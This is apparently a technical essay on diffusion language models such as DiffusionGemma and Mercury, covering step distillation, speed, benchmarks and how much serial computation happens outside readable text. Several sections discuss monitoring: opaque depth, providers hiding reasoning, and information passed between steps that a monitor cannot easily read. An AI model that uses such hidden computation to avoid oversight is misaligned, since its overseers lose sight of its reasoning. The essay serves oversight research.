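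A faster decoding rule can reduce the number of steps without changing the network's weights. For example, in *Trajectory-Level Speculative Decoding for Diffusion Language Models*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) noticed that threshold unmasking often fills only one to three positions of a 32-position block because the network has low confidence in its predictions for the rest. The right token is often among the network's top three candidates, so their decoder builds several drafts with different candidates in the uncertain positions, checks them all in one pass and continues from a draft that matches the network's predictions. This takes 30–40% fewer steps and changes accuracy by less than 1%.

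A rule like this doesn't change what the network predicts from a given canvas, so it saves steps only where the network was already close to the right token. *Progressive Refinement Regulation for Accelerating Diffusion Language Model Decoding* (2026) likewise distinguishes distillation, which compresses the denoising process itself, from decoding rules, which only change where computation is used.

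Suppose a model computes 17 × 24 by writing 340 and 68, then their sum, 408. A good decoding rule can fill in 340 and 68 in the same step, since neither depends on the other. But if the network can't add two numbers until they are on the canvas, it can't fill in 408 until the next step. Distillation could teach the network to produce 408 in the first step.

### DiffusionGemma's two stages of training

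DiffusionGemma's developers first taught Gemma 4 to denoise. The model soon gave good direct answers, but it took much longer to learn written reasoning because it kept stuttering or looping. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the two training stages together used less than 10% as many training tokens as Gemma 4 itself.

After the first stage, the model worked well if it had enough steps. Its scores kept rising as the developers raised the cap from 48 steps to 192, which is only about 1.3 tokens per step for a 256-token canvas. With a cap of 48, it produced the repetitive loops described earlier. These loops also made the model look faster than it was, because repeated text is easy to predict, so the entropy fell and the stopping rule ended denoising early.

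The second stage combined distillation with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores highly. The model acted as its own teacher, writing answers with a high cap on steps. A single objective then rewarded good answers and trained the model to reach them in fewer steps. As its predictions became more certain, the teacher stopped earlier, so later training used increasingly short runs. The model kept getting faster even after its rewards had levelled off.

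This stage raised the average score on GPQA Diamond (a subset of the GPQA science questions) and LiveCodeBench (competition programming problems) by 10 points. The starting speed was five tokens per forward pass, or about 51 passes for a full canvas. The developers were therefore probably comparing the final model with a first-stage model capped at more than 48 passes, not the one that fell into loops.

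Of the eightfold fall in passes mentioned earlier, a factor of four comes from writing nearly 20 tokens per pass instead of 5, and a factor of two comes from nearly halving the length of answers. Reinforcement learning often lengthens an autoregressive model's reasoning instead. The developers acknowledge that DiffusionGemma gives up some of the ability that longer reasoning usually brings.

### Stopping when the predictions settle

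DiffusionGemma's stopping rule allows an average entropy of at most 0.005 per position, or a total of 1.28 over the whole canvas. A position with its probability split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.69, so the model can stop with one such position on the canvas but not with two.

The developers report that stopping early, after about 12 steps on average, does not reduce quality. Two or three steps can be enough when the prompt largely determines the output, as when the model copies data into a set format or corrects a short program. Harder programming problems take more steps. LiveCodeBench averages 13.8 steps per canvas, between HumanEval and Codeforces.

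These averages show how long the network stays uncertain, which may differ from how much serial calculation it needs. A hard program might take more steps because each line depends on a calculation in the line before, or because the model has to choose among many ways to write it. The loops after the first stage are an extreme case of the mismatch, since the model became certain very quickly while its reasoning failed.

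The developers also tested the final model with early stopping and the falling temperature switched off. Its average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench rose steadily as the step cap increased to 48, then improved little, whereas the first-stage model had kept improving up to 192. The second stage therefore reduced the benefit of steps beyond 48, but a differently trained model might still make good use of them.

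### Why the gain does not show that depth was unnecessary

DiffusionGemma's score rose while its total serial depth fell, but reward training took place at the same time. Reward training might have raised the score by 15 points, for example, while the cut in steps lowered it by five. To separate the two effects, the developers would need to give a second model the same reward training without teaching it to use fewer steps, then compare the two models, each at its best number of steps.

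The first-stage model may also have wasted many of its steps. The same thing seems to have happened in a much weaker model, PlaidQ, which denoises continuous vectors and writes code. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) measures how often at least one of ten attempts solves a problem:

| Version of PlaidQ | HumanEval | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Original, best result with 128–512 steps | 28.6% | 35.2% |
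| Distilled, 16 steps | 31.8% | 40.5% |
| Original, 4 steps | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Distilled, 4 steps | 15.9% | 30.9% |

The distilled model does better with 16 steps than the original does with at least eight times as many, so most of the original's steps were not essential for writing these programs. With four steps, however, the distilled model solves only half as many HumanEval problems as it does with 16.

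Distillation can also make text easier to write in parallel without improving the network's ability to calculate. In the earlier physicist example, a model trained to always answer "Marie Curie" can write both tokens in a single step without a mismatch. It needs no more depth to do this, but its answers are less varied.

*LightningRL* (2026) trains a model with rewards for both accuracy and parallel writing. The model only has to find some ways of writing that are both fast and correct, rather than write quickly in every possible way. It averages 7.32 tokens per forward pass on mathematics and code. DiffusionGemma's second stage similarly reduces entropy and rewards correct answers, so some of its speed may come from writing in more predictable ways.

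### What DiffusionGemma loses on benchmarks

DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time, like the model it came from. Comparing the two modes helps to separate the effects of diffusion from the general effects of retraining. The scores below are for thinking mode:

| Benchmark | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, autoregressive | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | Points lost between modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
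| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 0.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 | 1.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 | 2.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 98.8 | 98.2 | 94.5 | 3.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 6.6 |
| Putnam (university mathematics competition) | 81.0 | 74.7 | 67.4 | 7.3 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (varied reasoning) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 | 11.5 |
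| AIME 2026 (school mathematics competition) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 15.1 |

On Codeforces, which uses a rating instead of a percentage, the same three versions score 1,718, 1,569 and 1,429.

The largest losses are on hard reasoning. Diffusion mode is 15 points behind autoregressive mode on AIME but level with it on GSM8K. Part of this contrast comes from the tests. Nearly every version gets nearly every GSM8K question right, which leaves little room for a difference. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the 15-point gap amounts to four or five questions.

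A shortage of depth alone does not explain the results on code. LiveCodeBench is much harder than HumanEval, yet its score drops less between the two modes. On HumanEval's 164 problems, failures rise from three to nine. Short programs should not need unusual depth, so mismatched tokens are a more likely cause. But LiveCodeBench answers take about 582 passes on average, compared with 56 for HumanEval, so the model may be making up for some missing depth on hard programs by writing more.

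Retraining, rather than the use of fewer steps, also caused much of the LiveCodeBench loss. DiffusionGemma scores eight points below Gemma 4 in diffusion mode, and it still scores 5.7 points below in autoregressive mode, where every token gets a full forward pass. On AIME, by contrast, autoregressive mode accounts for only about four of the 19 points lost.

The rest of the AIME gap could come from less serial depth, factorisation error or shorter answers. On the seven benchmarks the developers used to compare speed, autoregressive mode averages 5,184 passes per answer and diffusion mode about 267. Diffusion mode also writes 23% fewer tokens. Allowing more steps does not seem to help much, at least on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, where the final model gained little beyond 48 steps. If the model lacks serial computation on those tests, it has not learned to make up for it with extra steps.

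The developers give several other reasons for the deficit. They converted an autoregressive model instead of training a diffusion model from scratch, kept the first stage short to save computing power, and optimized the second for speed. They also reused Gemma 4's architecture and training data mixture, which may not suit diffusion.

### dParallel after training

dParallel trains without reward-based reinforcement learning, so it shows the effect of distillation more clearly. Chen and colleagues had LLaDA and Dream answer questions slowly, discarded LLaDA's wrong answers, and trained on the rest. For LLaDA, they masked half the tokens in one 32-token block and all the tokens in later blocks, then trained the network to restore the masked tokens in that one block.

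The training uses two losses. The first trains the network to predict the correct token in the usual way, but has little effect once the network ranks that token first. The second therefore lowers the entropy at positions where the network's top prediction is already correct, so that the network becomes certain about more positions at the same time.

| Model and benchmark | Before training, 256 steps | After training (average steps) |
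|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 75.7% | 76.1% (30) |
| LLaDA, MATH | 33.5% | 31.5% (46) |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 38.4% | 40.2% (33) |
| LLaDA, MBPP | 42.4% | 40.8% (24) |
| Dream, GSM8K | 82.9% | 82.1% (39) |
| Dream, MATH | 39.5% | 38.3% (63) |
| Dream, HumanEval | 52.4% | 54.3% (37) |
| Dream, MBPP | 58.8% | 56.2% (29) |

On GSM8K, LLaDA's longest chain falls from 8,192 layer applications to 960 with no loss of accuracy. The trained models take 53–65% fewer steps for LLaDA and 32–48% fewer for Dream, compared with the confidence threshold tested in the previous section.

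Both losses were necessary. Trained with only the first, LLaDA scored 73.5% on GSM8K in 53 steps. With only the second, it took 23 steps but scored 57.8%, because it had learned to make confident predictions without learning to stay close to its original answers.

LLaDA's training questions were all mathematical, but it also became faster at writing code, so it probably didn't learn only shortcuts for particular calculations. A more general ability to commit to several tokens at once would explain both improvements.

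MATH is the only one of these benchmarks where LLaDA's loss looks too large to be chance. A drop of two points over 5,000 problems is about twice the standard error, whereas the gains on HumanEval are only three problems for each model. The loss on MATH may reflect missing depth or, as before, the greater risk of inconsistency in longer solutions.

### Fewer steps on harder problems

In *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a student model on partly finished drafts from slow runs of the same model, which serves as the teacher. The student learns to produce the teacher's final text directly from each draft. The training objective favours the teacher's most likely answers over covering every alternative. An additional term gives more weight to tokens the teacher filled in early, because later tokens depend on them.

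They argue that drafts are essential for masked diffusion. Every many-step run starts from the same fully masked sequence, so training only on the jump from that sequence to the final text cannot change how strongly the tokens depend on one another. A draft that already contains "Marie" determines which surname should follow. They prove that, under mild assumptions, training on such drafts reduces factorisation error on average.

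They tested the method, called T3D, on SDAR-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that writes small blocks from left to right and uses diffusion within each block. With four-token blocks, four steps per block fill one token at a time and one step fills the whole block at once:

| Benchmark | Original, 4 steps | Original, 1 step | T3D, 2 steps | T3D, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.8% | 41.1% | 83.9% | 69.9% |
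| MATH-500 | 68.0% | 13.8% | 60.0% | 47.8% |
| MBPP | 58.6% | 14.0% | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| HumanEval | 72.0% | 18.3% | 51.8% | 23.8% |

With one step per block, training recovers about 60% of the loss on both mathematics benchmarks, but only 19% on MBPP and 10% on HumanEval. The remaining loss is greatest on code, where a single inconsistent token can ruin the answer. If depth were the main problem, training should recover less on competition mathematics than on school mathematics, but it recovers about the same share on both. Part of the difference between mathematics and code may come from the training questions, since those for mathematics came from MATH's own training set and those for code came from a separate collection.

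Zhang and colleagues also trained SDAR-4B with dParallel's method and then ran it at one token per step. It scored 2.9% on GSM8K, compared with 89.8% for the original model in the same setting. The extra steps gave the model more serial depth, so a shortage of depth cannot explain the drop. Zhang and colleagues were testing a competing method, T3D, and used a model that Chen and colleagues did not. Still, the result shows that step distillation can leave a model unable to use extra steps, which is a reason for caution about DiffusionGemma's plateau at 48 steps. T3D avoided the problem, scoring 89.3% on GSM8K and 70.0% on MATH-500 at full steps.

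*Temporal Self-Distillation* (Xu, Miele and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's later predictions as targets for its earlier ones. The method runs the model and records the probabilities it gives for each position just before filling that position. It then trains the model's predictions for that position at earlier steps to match those probabilities. It gives little or no weight to runs that produce wrong answers.

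For mathematics and code, long correct answers also count for less. With a target length of 100 tokens on a 256-position canvas, a correct 178-token answer would have half the usual weight under the strictest setting. Developers who use such a rule train the model to write less while reducing its steps, so it has less opportunity to make up for the lost depth by writing more.

The method worked best on simple planning tasks. In Countdown, where the model must combine three numbers to reach a target, the trained model scored about 80% in 20 passes. The starting model peaked slightly higher but needed about 100 passes. On GSM8K with 30 passes, the method raised LLaDA's score from below 40% to nearly 80%.

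The benefit was smaller on harder problems. On MATH-500, the trained model scored 30–33% with relatively few passes, but the original model kept improving beyond 80 passes and reached the highest score. The original also scored slightly higher on LiveCodeBench at its slowest setting. Xu and colleagues write that their method "speeds up inference but does not add capability", because it trains the model on predictions it would eventually have made anyway.

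The available AIME results cover too few questions to settle whether very hard problems need the lost steps. *Learning to Couple* (2026) tests a method for denoising dependent tokens jointly in LLaDA-2.0-mini, a later model in the LLaDA family. On AIME 2025, the faster version matches the original model's score of 10% in about a quarter of the time, but 10% is only three of the 30 questions. Several other methods score higher when given more time.

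Researchers who train models for better reasoning rather than speed may still avoid parallel decoding. The main mathematics and code tests in *dOPSD* (2026) use one step per generated token, because filling more than one token per step "degrades quality sharply".

### How much calculation training can move into one pass

Sudoku results are better evidence than these benchmarks that training can replace steps with computation within a pass, because each puzzle has a single solution. Before fine-tuning, DiffusionGemma used an average of 40.7 steps per canvas and solved none of the test puzzles. After its developers trained a small set of additional weights on other Sudoku puzzles, it solved 84.4% in an average of 10.7 steps.

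Each puzzle has only one correct grid, so the improvement must come from better predictions. The result shows that a long run may contain little useful calculation, and that a short run can solve problems involving chains of deductions. But the puzzles all have the same form, and the network may have learned to recognise patterns specific to Sudoku. DiffusionGemma might not gain as much on problems that each need a different chain of reasoning.

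Distillation can recover accuracy lost to poor coordination between tokens and remove steps that did no useful work. It can also move some calculation from later passes into earlier ones if the network has layers to spare. LLaDA may have spare layers, since it kept most of its accuracy after losing six of its 32. The remaining accuracy losses on MATH, AIME and code could come from a lack of spare layers, but also from imperfect training or remaining factorisation error.

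Training does not make the network deeper, so it cannot raise the limit on serial computation in one pass. Suppose one pass could compute at most ten successive rows of Rule 110. If the original model computed only two rows per pass, it would reach row 24 in 12 steps, and distillation could extend this to at most row 120 in the same 12. To go further, the model would need more steps, more layers or another canvas.

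## What commercial fast diffusion models disclose

Training affects how well a model performs with few steps, but whoever runs the model chooses the number of steps. For a company that sells access to a model, the main reason to use few steps is speed. Inception, the start-up behind Mercury, argues that the rest of the industry has tried to get faster with specialised chips, better serving software and compressed models. Of these, only compression can shorten the chain of computation behind a token, for instance by removing layers. Diffusion shortens it by running the network fewer times.

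### Why fewer passes mean less waiting

A chip serving a single user spends most of each forward pass fetching the model's weights, so the user's wait depends mainly on how many passes must run one after another.

Processing more positions in a pass adds comparatively little GPU time. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, a DiffusionGemma pass over 256 positions on one H100 takes only 3.2 times as much GPU time as a Gemma 4 pass over one position. Much of the extra time comes from the mixture-of-experts layers. One token uses eight experts per layer, while 256 tokens together use about 84, so the GPU has to fetch more weights.

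Speed is the product of two quantities:

tokens per second = passes per second × tokens per pass

DiffusionGemma takes 13.56 milliseconds per pass, or about 74 passes per second. At 19.74 tokens per pass, it generates 1,456 tokens per second. Gemma 4 runs 204 passes per second and generates one token per pass.

Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) argue in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that faster generation lets a model think through longer chains of reasoning in the same time. DiffusionGemma does produce seven times as much text per second as Gemma 4, but it runs the same stack of layers 74 times per second instead of 204, so it has only about a third of the serial depth. The extra text can help a model check many cases or try several solutions in parallel, but it cannot provide a longer chain of dependent calculations than Gemma 4 would have completed in the same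 time.

On a busy server, one fetch of the weights serves many users' requests. In the DiffusionGemma team's tests, Gemma 4 began to produce more total text per chip than DiffusionGemma at around 32 simultaneous requests, although the team had not tuned DiffusionGemma for large batches. At that point arithmetic becomes the scarce resource, and a diffusion model needs a lot of it because every step recalculates the whole canvas. Cutting steps, which saves time on a quiet server, therefore saves money on a busy one.

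### What customers use the speed for

In *Introducing Mercury 2*, Inception's chief executive, Stefano Ermon, promotes the model's speed by arguing that businesses increasingly run AI in loops, where an agent calls a model dozens of times per task and every delay adds to the total. Faster calls let the agent make more of them. If each call returns readable text, the extra calls add serial computation that an overseer can follow, although the model has less depth within each call.

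Phone agents have the tightest time limits. Ermon writes in *Introducing Mercury 2.5* that Mercury brought the median response time close to 170 milliseconds at OpenCall, which builds AI phone agents. At DiffusionGemma's rate, that is enough time for 12 or 13 passes, about what DiffusionGemma uses on an average canvas. Newer chips would allow more passes and network delays fewer, but a 48-step canvas would be hard to fit in either way.

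Augment Code, which makes coding tools, uses Mercury to condense the history of long sessions. Switching to Mercury cut the time for this from about 150 seconds to 27. Other customers use Mercury to rewrite search queries, rerank results, choose tools and summarise sources. Most of these tasks involve copying, sorting or condensing text the model already has, so they probably need little serial depth. Inception chose these examples, but they suggest a fast model can sell well without being tested on long calculations in which each step depends on the last.

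### What the developers publish

Inception has described its models in a technical report and several launch posts, which include speeds but not the quantities that determine serial depth:

| Model | Speed claimed (tokens per second) | Hardware | Steps per canvas | Layers and canvas size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury Coder Mini | 1,109 | Nvidia H100 | Not published | Not published |
| Mercury Coder Small | 737 | Nvidia H100 | Not published | Not published |
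| Mercury 2 | 1,009 | Nvidia Blackwell | "a small number" | Not published |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,107 | Nvidia, model not named | Not published | Not published |

*Mercury* (Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on Mercury Coder, describes a transformer that starts from random noise and changes several tokens at once. It does not specify the number of noise levels, whether the noise consists of blanks or random tokens, or whether vectors pass from step to step. An outsider therefore cannot place Mercury among the designs compared earlier, whose opaque depths differ widely. Ermon compares Mercury 2 to an editor revising a full draft, which suggests that the model can replace tokens and so leave intermediate results out of the finished text.

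The secrecy is selective. Kuleshov, a senior contributor to the Mercury report, and his colleagues tabulate the noise process, block size, sampler and parameter count of three open model families. The block sizes are 32 tokens for LLaDA, 256 for DiffusionGemma and 16 for Nvidia's Nemotron Diffusion. They discuss Mercury's speed in a paragraph but omit the model from the table.

Mercury 2.5 came out later in 2026. Ermon says it is, to Inception's knowledge, the largest diffusion language model ever trained, but he does not give its size. The open model LLaDA 2.1 Flash has 100 billion parameters, so Mercury 2.5 should have more if "largest" refers to parameters rather than training compute. Inception has also previewed a voice version and started training a larger model.

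The abstract of *Seed Diffusion* claims that ByteDance's Seed Diffusion Preview generates 2,146 tokens per second on Nvidia H20 chips, with competitive results on standard benchmarks. The paper's summary on the model-sharing site Hugging Face claims better speed and quality than Mercury and Gemini Diffusion. Because the hardware differs, this comparison is between whole systems and does not show that Seed Diffusion takes fewer steps. Gemini Diffusion, an earlier Google DeepMind model, is available only through a proprietary interface, like Mercury, according to the DiffusionGemma report, so outside researchers cannot count its passes or change its step cap.

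### Scores on easy and hard tasks

If cutting steps removes depth that hard problems need, commercial diffusion models should match autoregressive models on easy tasks and fall behind on hard ones. The Mercury Coder results on an easy benchmark (HumanEval) and a hard one (LiveCodeBench) seem to fit at first:

| Model | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury Coder Mini | 88.0% | 17.0% | 1,109 |
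| Mercury Coder Small | 90.0% | 25.0% | 737 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 18.0% | 201 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 88.0% | 23.0% | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.0% | 31.0% | 61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2% | 38.0% | 76 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.1% | 36.0% | 27 |

Mercury Coder Small is level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HumanEval and 13 points behind it on LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o Mini, which writes one token at a time, shows a similar pattern, two points behind Sonnet on HumanEval and 15 behind on LiveCodeBench. Small models generally do well on easy benchmarks and badly on hard ones, whatever their decoding method. Among the models built for speed, Mercury Coder Small is in the middle on LiveCodeBench, ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and GPT-4o Mini and behind Claude 3.5 Haiku.

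Mercury Coder Small also beats Mercury Coder Mini on LiveCodeBench but runs a third more slowly. Khanna and colleagues attribute the better scores to Small's larger size. A larger network takes longer per pass, which could explain the lower speed, but Small may also take more steps or have more layers. Each of these would change its serial depth differently.

Newer results don't suggest a general failure on hard problems. When the DiffusionGemma team tested Mercury 2 at high reasoning effort, it scored 91.7% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, above Gemma 4 (88.3%) and DiffusionGemma. Its answers across seven benchmarks were about as long as DiffusionGemma's. Mercury 2 did worse than Gemma 4 on GPQA Diamond (75.2% against 82.3%) and much worse on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (48.9% against 64.8%). Its AIME result shows that a diffusion model can do well in a hard mathematics competition, but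 its size, training data and number of steps are unknown, so its scores are weak evidence of how much depth the competition requires.

Inception could supply better evidence by publishing the scores of one set of weights at several step counts, and it may well have those scores already. According to Khanna and colleagues, its serving software can "automatically navigate the speed/quality trade-off under production workloads". If the software does this by changing the number of steps, a request sent at a busy time could get less serial computation than the same request at a quiet time. Benchmark scores from a quiet server would then overstate the quality customers get at peak times.

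### Estimating the number of steps from speed

An outsider who knows a model's speed can estimate its tokens per pass by guessing how many passes the hardware runs per second. Tests of open models provide some basis for that guess. In the DiffusionGemma team's tests, Nemotron Diffusion 14B wrote 49 tokens per second at 1.79 per pass, or about 27 passes per second. LLaDA 2.1 Flash, running on eight newer chips, wrote 375 tokens per second at 4.63 per pass, or 81 passes per second.

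Mercury Coder Mini's 1,109 tokens per second would give these results at different pass rates. The highest is Gemma 4's rate when it writes one token at a time:

| Assumed passes per second | Tokens per pass | Passes per 1,000 tokens | Passes for a 256-token canvas | Passes for a 1,024-token canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 41 | 24 | 6 | 25 |
| 81 | 14 | 73 | 19 | 75 |
| 204 | 5.4 | 184 | 47 | 188 |

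Total serial depth per token depends only on the number of layers and the tokens produced per pass, not on canvas size. To match Mercury's speed one token at a time, an autoregressive model would have to finish each pass in 0.9 milliseconds, while Gemma 4 takes 4.9. Mercury Coder Mini therefore almost certainly runs several times fewer sequential passes per token than an ordinary autoregressive model. In the test reported earlier, Mercury became worse at shuffling as the queues got longer, which also suggests that it fills several positions at once.

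The number of steps per canvas is much less certain. It ranges from 6 to 188 in the table, and opaque depth would vary as widely if the drafts are unreadable. The table rules out some combinations. At 27 passes per second, the model must produce 41 tokens per pass, so its canvas must have at least 41 positions.

A delay also limits the number of passes, without any assumption about the canvas. On Copilot Arena, a site where programmers compare code completions, Mercury Coder Mini took 0.25 seconds on average, which is time for about 20 passes at 81 per second. (The report's text gives 25 milliseconds, but 0.25 seconds is the figure in its table and fits better with its claim that Mercury was about four times as fast as GPT-4o Mini, which took 0.84.)

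End-to-end delays are harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* reports Inception's figures of 1.7 seconds for Mercury 2, 14.4 for Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning. At its claimed speed, Mercury 2 can write about 1,700 tokens in 1.7 seconds. A model that writes a longer answer takes longer even at the same speed, so the ratio of the delays is not the ratio of passes per token.

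The speeds themselves depend heavily on who measures them. The DiffusionGemma team sent requests to Mercury 2 in July 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. For each benchmark they fitted the total time of a request to a simple equation:

time = α × new input tokens + β × output tokens + γ

Here α is the time to read one token, β is the time to write one, and γ is a fixed overhead that includes network delays, so the writing speed is 1/β. At high effort, they got averages of 489 tokens per second on two benchmarks and 600 on seven, compared with the 1,009 that Inception claims. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measured a median of about 987. Different hardware, serving settings or questions may explain the gap. If the model runs 75 passes per second on a 256-token canvas, each canvas takes 39 passes at 489 tokens per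 second and 19 at 1,009.

Mercury 2 also seems to vary its number of steps with the text. It generated 526 tokens per second on LiveCodeBench and 453 on GPQA Diamond, and DiffusionGemma is likewise faster on code. Some of Mercury 2's answers got stuck in loops and ran to 50,000 tokens at extremely high speed. A stopping rule like DiffusionGemma's would explain that speed, because loops can trigger it early, but a fixed number of steps per canvas would not.

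Even for an open model, average speed is a poor guide to the number of passes behind a typical long answer. DiffusionGemma averages 7,534 tokens per answer and 18.5 tokens per pass on LiveCodeBench. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 407 passes, but the true average is 582, so the estimate misses almost a third of the serial computation. The hardest questions probably produce long answers with few tokens per pass. These answers add many passes to the total but count no more than any other answer in the average tokens per pass.

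A pass may also contain fewer layers than the full network. Kuleshov and colleagues describe designs in which a large encoder reads the finished text once and a light decoder does the repeated denoising. Such a model could run many quick steps and still have little total serial depth. Custom chips, by contrast, can increase speed without reducing depth, since a chip that runs an autoregressive model at 1,000 tokens per second completes 1,000 full passes every second.

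A company could resolve most of the uncertainty about its model's serial compute by publishing the average number of passes per answer and the number of layers in each pass. If it wants to keep its architecture secret, it could report depth as a multiple of a public model's, as Redwood Research suggests.

### Mercury 2's reasoning effort

Mercury 2 can reason before it answers, and customers can adjust how much. Inception calls this "tunable reasoning", and the DiffusionGemma team tested the medium and high settings:

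| Benchmark | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Putnam (university mathematics competition) | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 74.9% | 79.4% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (varied reasoning) | 43.8% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.7% | 75.2% |
| AIME 2026 (school mathematics competition) | 82.5% | 91.7% |
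| Average tokens per answer, seven benchmarks | 1,222 | 3,882 |

High effort makes answers about three times as long, which also triples the total serial depth if tokens per pass stay the same. The extra text helped on most of the harder tests, but not on Putnam, where there was plenty of room to improve. It did almost nothing for HumanEval and GSM8K, where medium effort already gets nearly everything right.

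A company could also raise effort by running more steps on each canvas, which would add computation without adding text and so should lower the number of tokens per second. Mercury 2's measured speed instead rose from 547 tokens per second at medium effort to 600 at high, so the setting probably works mainly by lengthening the reasoning. The evidence is weak, because the team believes the fast loops inflated the high-effort speed, and the loops could also distort the length. One 50,000-token answer in every hundred would add about 500 tokens to the average.

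OpenRouter counts thinking tokens and answer tokens separately, so customers can see how much Mercury 2 reasons. Ermon does not say in either launch post whether customers can also read the reasoning. Access to the reasoning matters as much for oversight as the number of steps, because the necessity argument helps an outside monitor only if the provider shows what the model wrote. A provider that hides the text could still monitor it internally.

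### Speculative decoding

Autoregressive models can also write several tokens per pass, through speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts a few tokens, typically eight, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces the rejected token with its own, and the small model resumes drafting from there.

The checking rule keeps the large model's probabilities exactly. If the small model proposes a token with probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the large model accepts it with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. After a rejection, it samples from the tokens that the small model had underrated, in proportion to p − q. Suppose the next word in a sentence about a train is "noon", "midnight" or "dawn":

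| Word | Large model (p) | Small model (q) | Proposed and accepted | Added after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| midnight | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| dawn | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The totals match the large model's own probabilities. The large model also scores each accepted token in a full pass that takes every earlier token into account, so speculative decoding causes no factorisation error.

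The DiffusionGemma report gives a rate of three to six tokens per pass for good speculative decoding. At that rate, the illustrative 30-layer network would write 256 tokens in 43 to 86 passes instead of 256. This cuts its own serial chain from 7,680 layer applications to between about 1,300 and 2,600, though the small model's passes add some depth. Using fewer passes does not reduce accuracy, because the number of passes adapts to the text. When the small model guesses correctly, the large model does not have to wait for its own earlier tokens. If a token depends on a calculation that the small model cannot do, the guess usually fails and the large model takes another pass.

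A model can therefore use far fewer sequential passes without performing worse or reasoning differently in text. Its written reasoning follows the same distribution as before, so a monitor reads the same kind of text, and the computation between readable tokens is still about one pass of the large model plus the drafting. Diffusion models such as DiffusionGemma have no comparable guarantee, because their samplers accept tokens based on the model's own confidence.

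Speculative decoding's guarantee limits its speed. A small model that drafts one token at a time has to run sequentially itself, and one that drafts all the positions at once makes more mistakes towards the end of the draft. In the DiffusionGemma team's comparison, Gemma 4's version of speculative decoding produced only 1.4 tokens per pass and raised Gemma 4's speed from 204 to 303 tokens per second. DiffusionGemma was nearly five times faster than that.

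In TiDAR, one network drafts by diffusion and then checks the draft autoregressively. DiffusionGemma can run the same way. With the exact checking rule, its output would have the same distribution as in its autoregressive mode, which does better on hard reasoning. *Free Draft-and-Verification* (2025) works towards lossless parallel decoding within diffusion models.

Providers can also reserve fast diffusion for the requests that suit it. The DiffusionGemma team suggests sending each request to the diffusion or autoregressive mode based on its difficulty and how long the user can wait. Inception's new Mercury Router does something similar with models from different companies. It uses a diffusion model to read each prompt and pass it to the model with the best mix of quality, speed and cost.

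## What passes between denoising steps

Inception and other commercial providers do not publish their models' drafts, so researchers study what happens between denoising steps in open models, mainly DiffusionGemma, LLaDA and Dream. To test whether a model needs some of the information that passes between steps, they run an ablation, in which they remove that information and check whether the model gets worse. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal vectors, to test whether those vectors contain some piece of information. This does not show whether the model uses the information. Case studies follow single runs step by step and show what a model can do, but not how often it does it.

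### Removing most of the self-conditioning signal

DiffusionGemma has either 28.6 or 1.1 times Gemma 4's opaque depth, depending mostly on whether its self-conditioning vectors can be interpreted, since the tokens on the canvas are already readable. Each vector is a blend of tokens, and Engels and colleagues tested how much of that blend the model needs. They kept the most likely tokens at their original weights and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, which erased any preference among the unlikely tokens.

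Suppose the network gives "noon" 60%, "midnight" 30% and "dawn" 8%, and divides the remaining 2% among thousands of other tokens. A cut-off of 3% keeps these three. Every other token then gets less than a ten-millionth of the probability, whether or not it fits the sentence.

The researchers applied such cuts at every position and every step while the model worked on programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. When they kept the eight most likely tokens at each position, or every token with a probability above 3%, scores matched those of the unmodified model. Stricter cuts tended to lower the scores.

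The model therefore does not need the long tail of unlikely tokens on these benchmarks, but the shortened vectors still hold far more information than written text. Specifying eight tokens from DiffusionGemma's vocabulary takes about 144 bits, and their probabilities would add 128 bits at 16 bits each, whereas a token on the canvas carries about 18 bits. Anyone reading everything that passes between steps would have to look at up to 2,048 candidate tokens after each step. Benchmark averages can hide a few problems on which the tail matters, and Engels and colleagues list the search for such problems as an open question.

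### A replication with a gentler sampler

Other researchers repeated the ablations in August 2026 and at first got a worse result. When they kept only the top few tokens, DiffusionGemma often repeated one token over and over and never reached an answer. They suspected the sampler, so they raised the cap from 48 steps to 96, lowered the entropy limit for accepting tokens from 0.1 to 0.02, and raised the temperature range from 0.8–0.4 to 1.0–0.5. The loops mostly disappeared, and the model kept most of its accuracy even when each vector represented only the most likely token.

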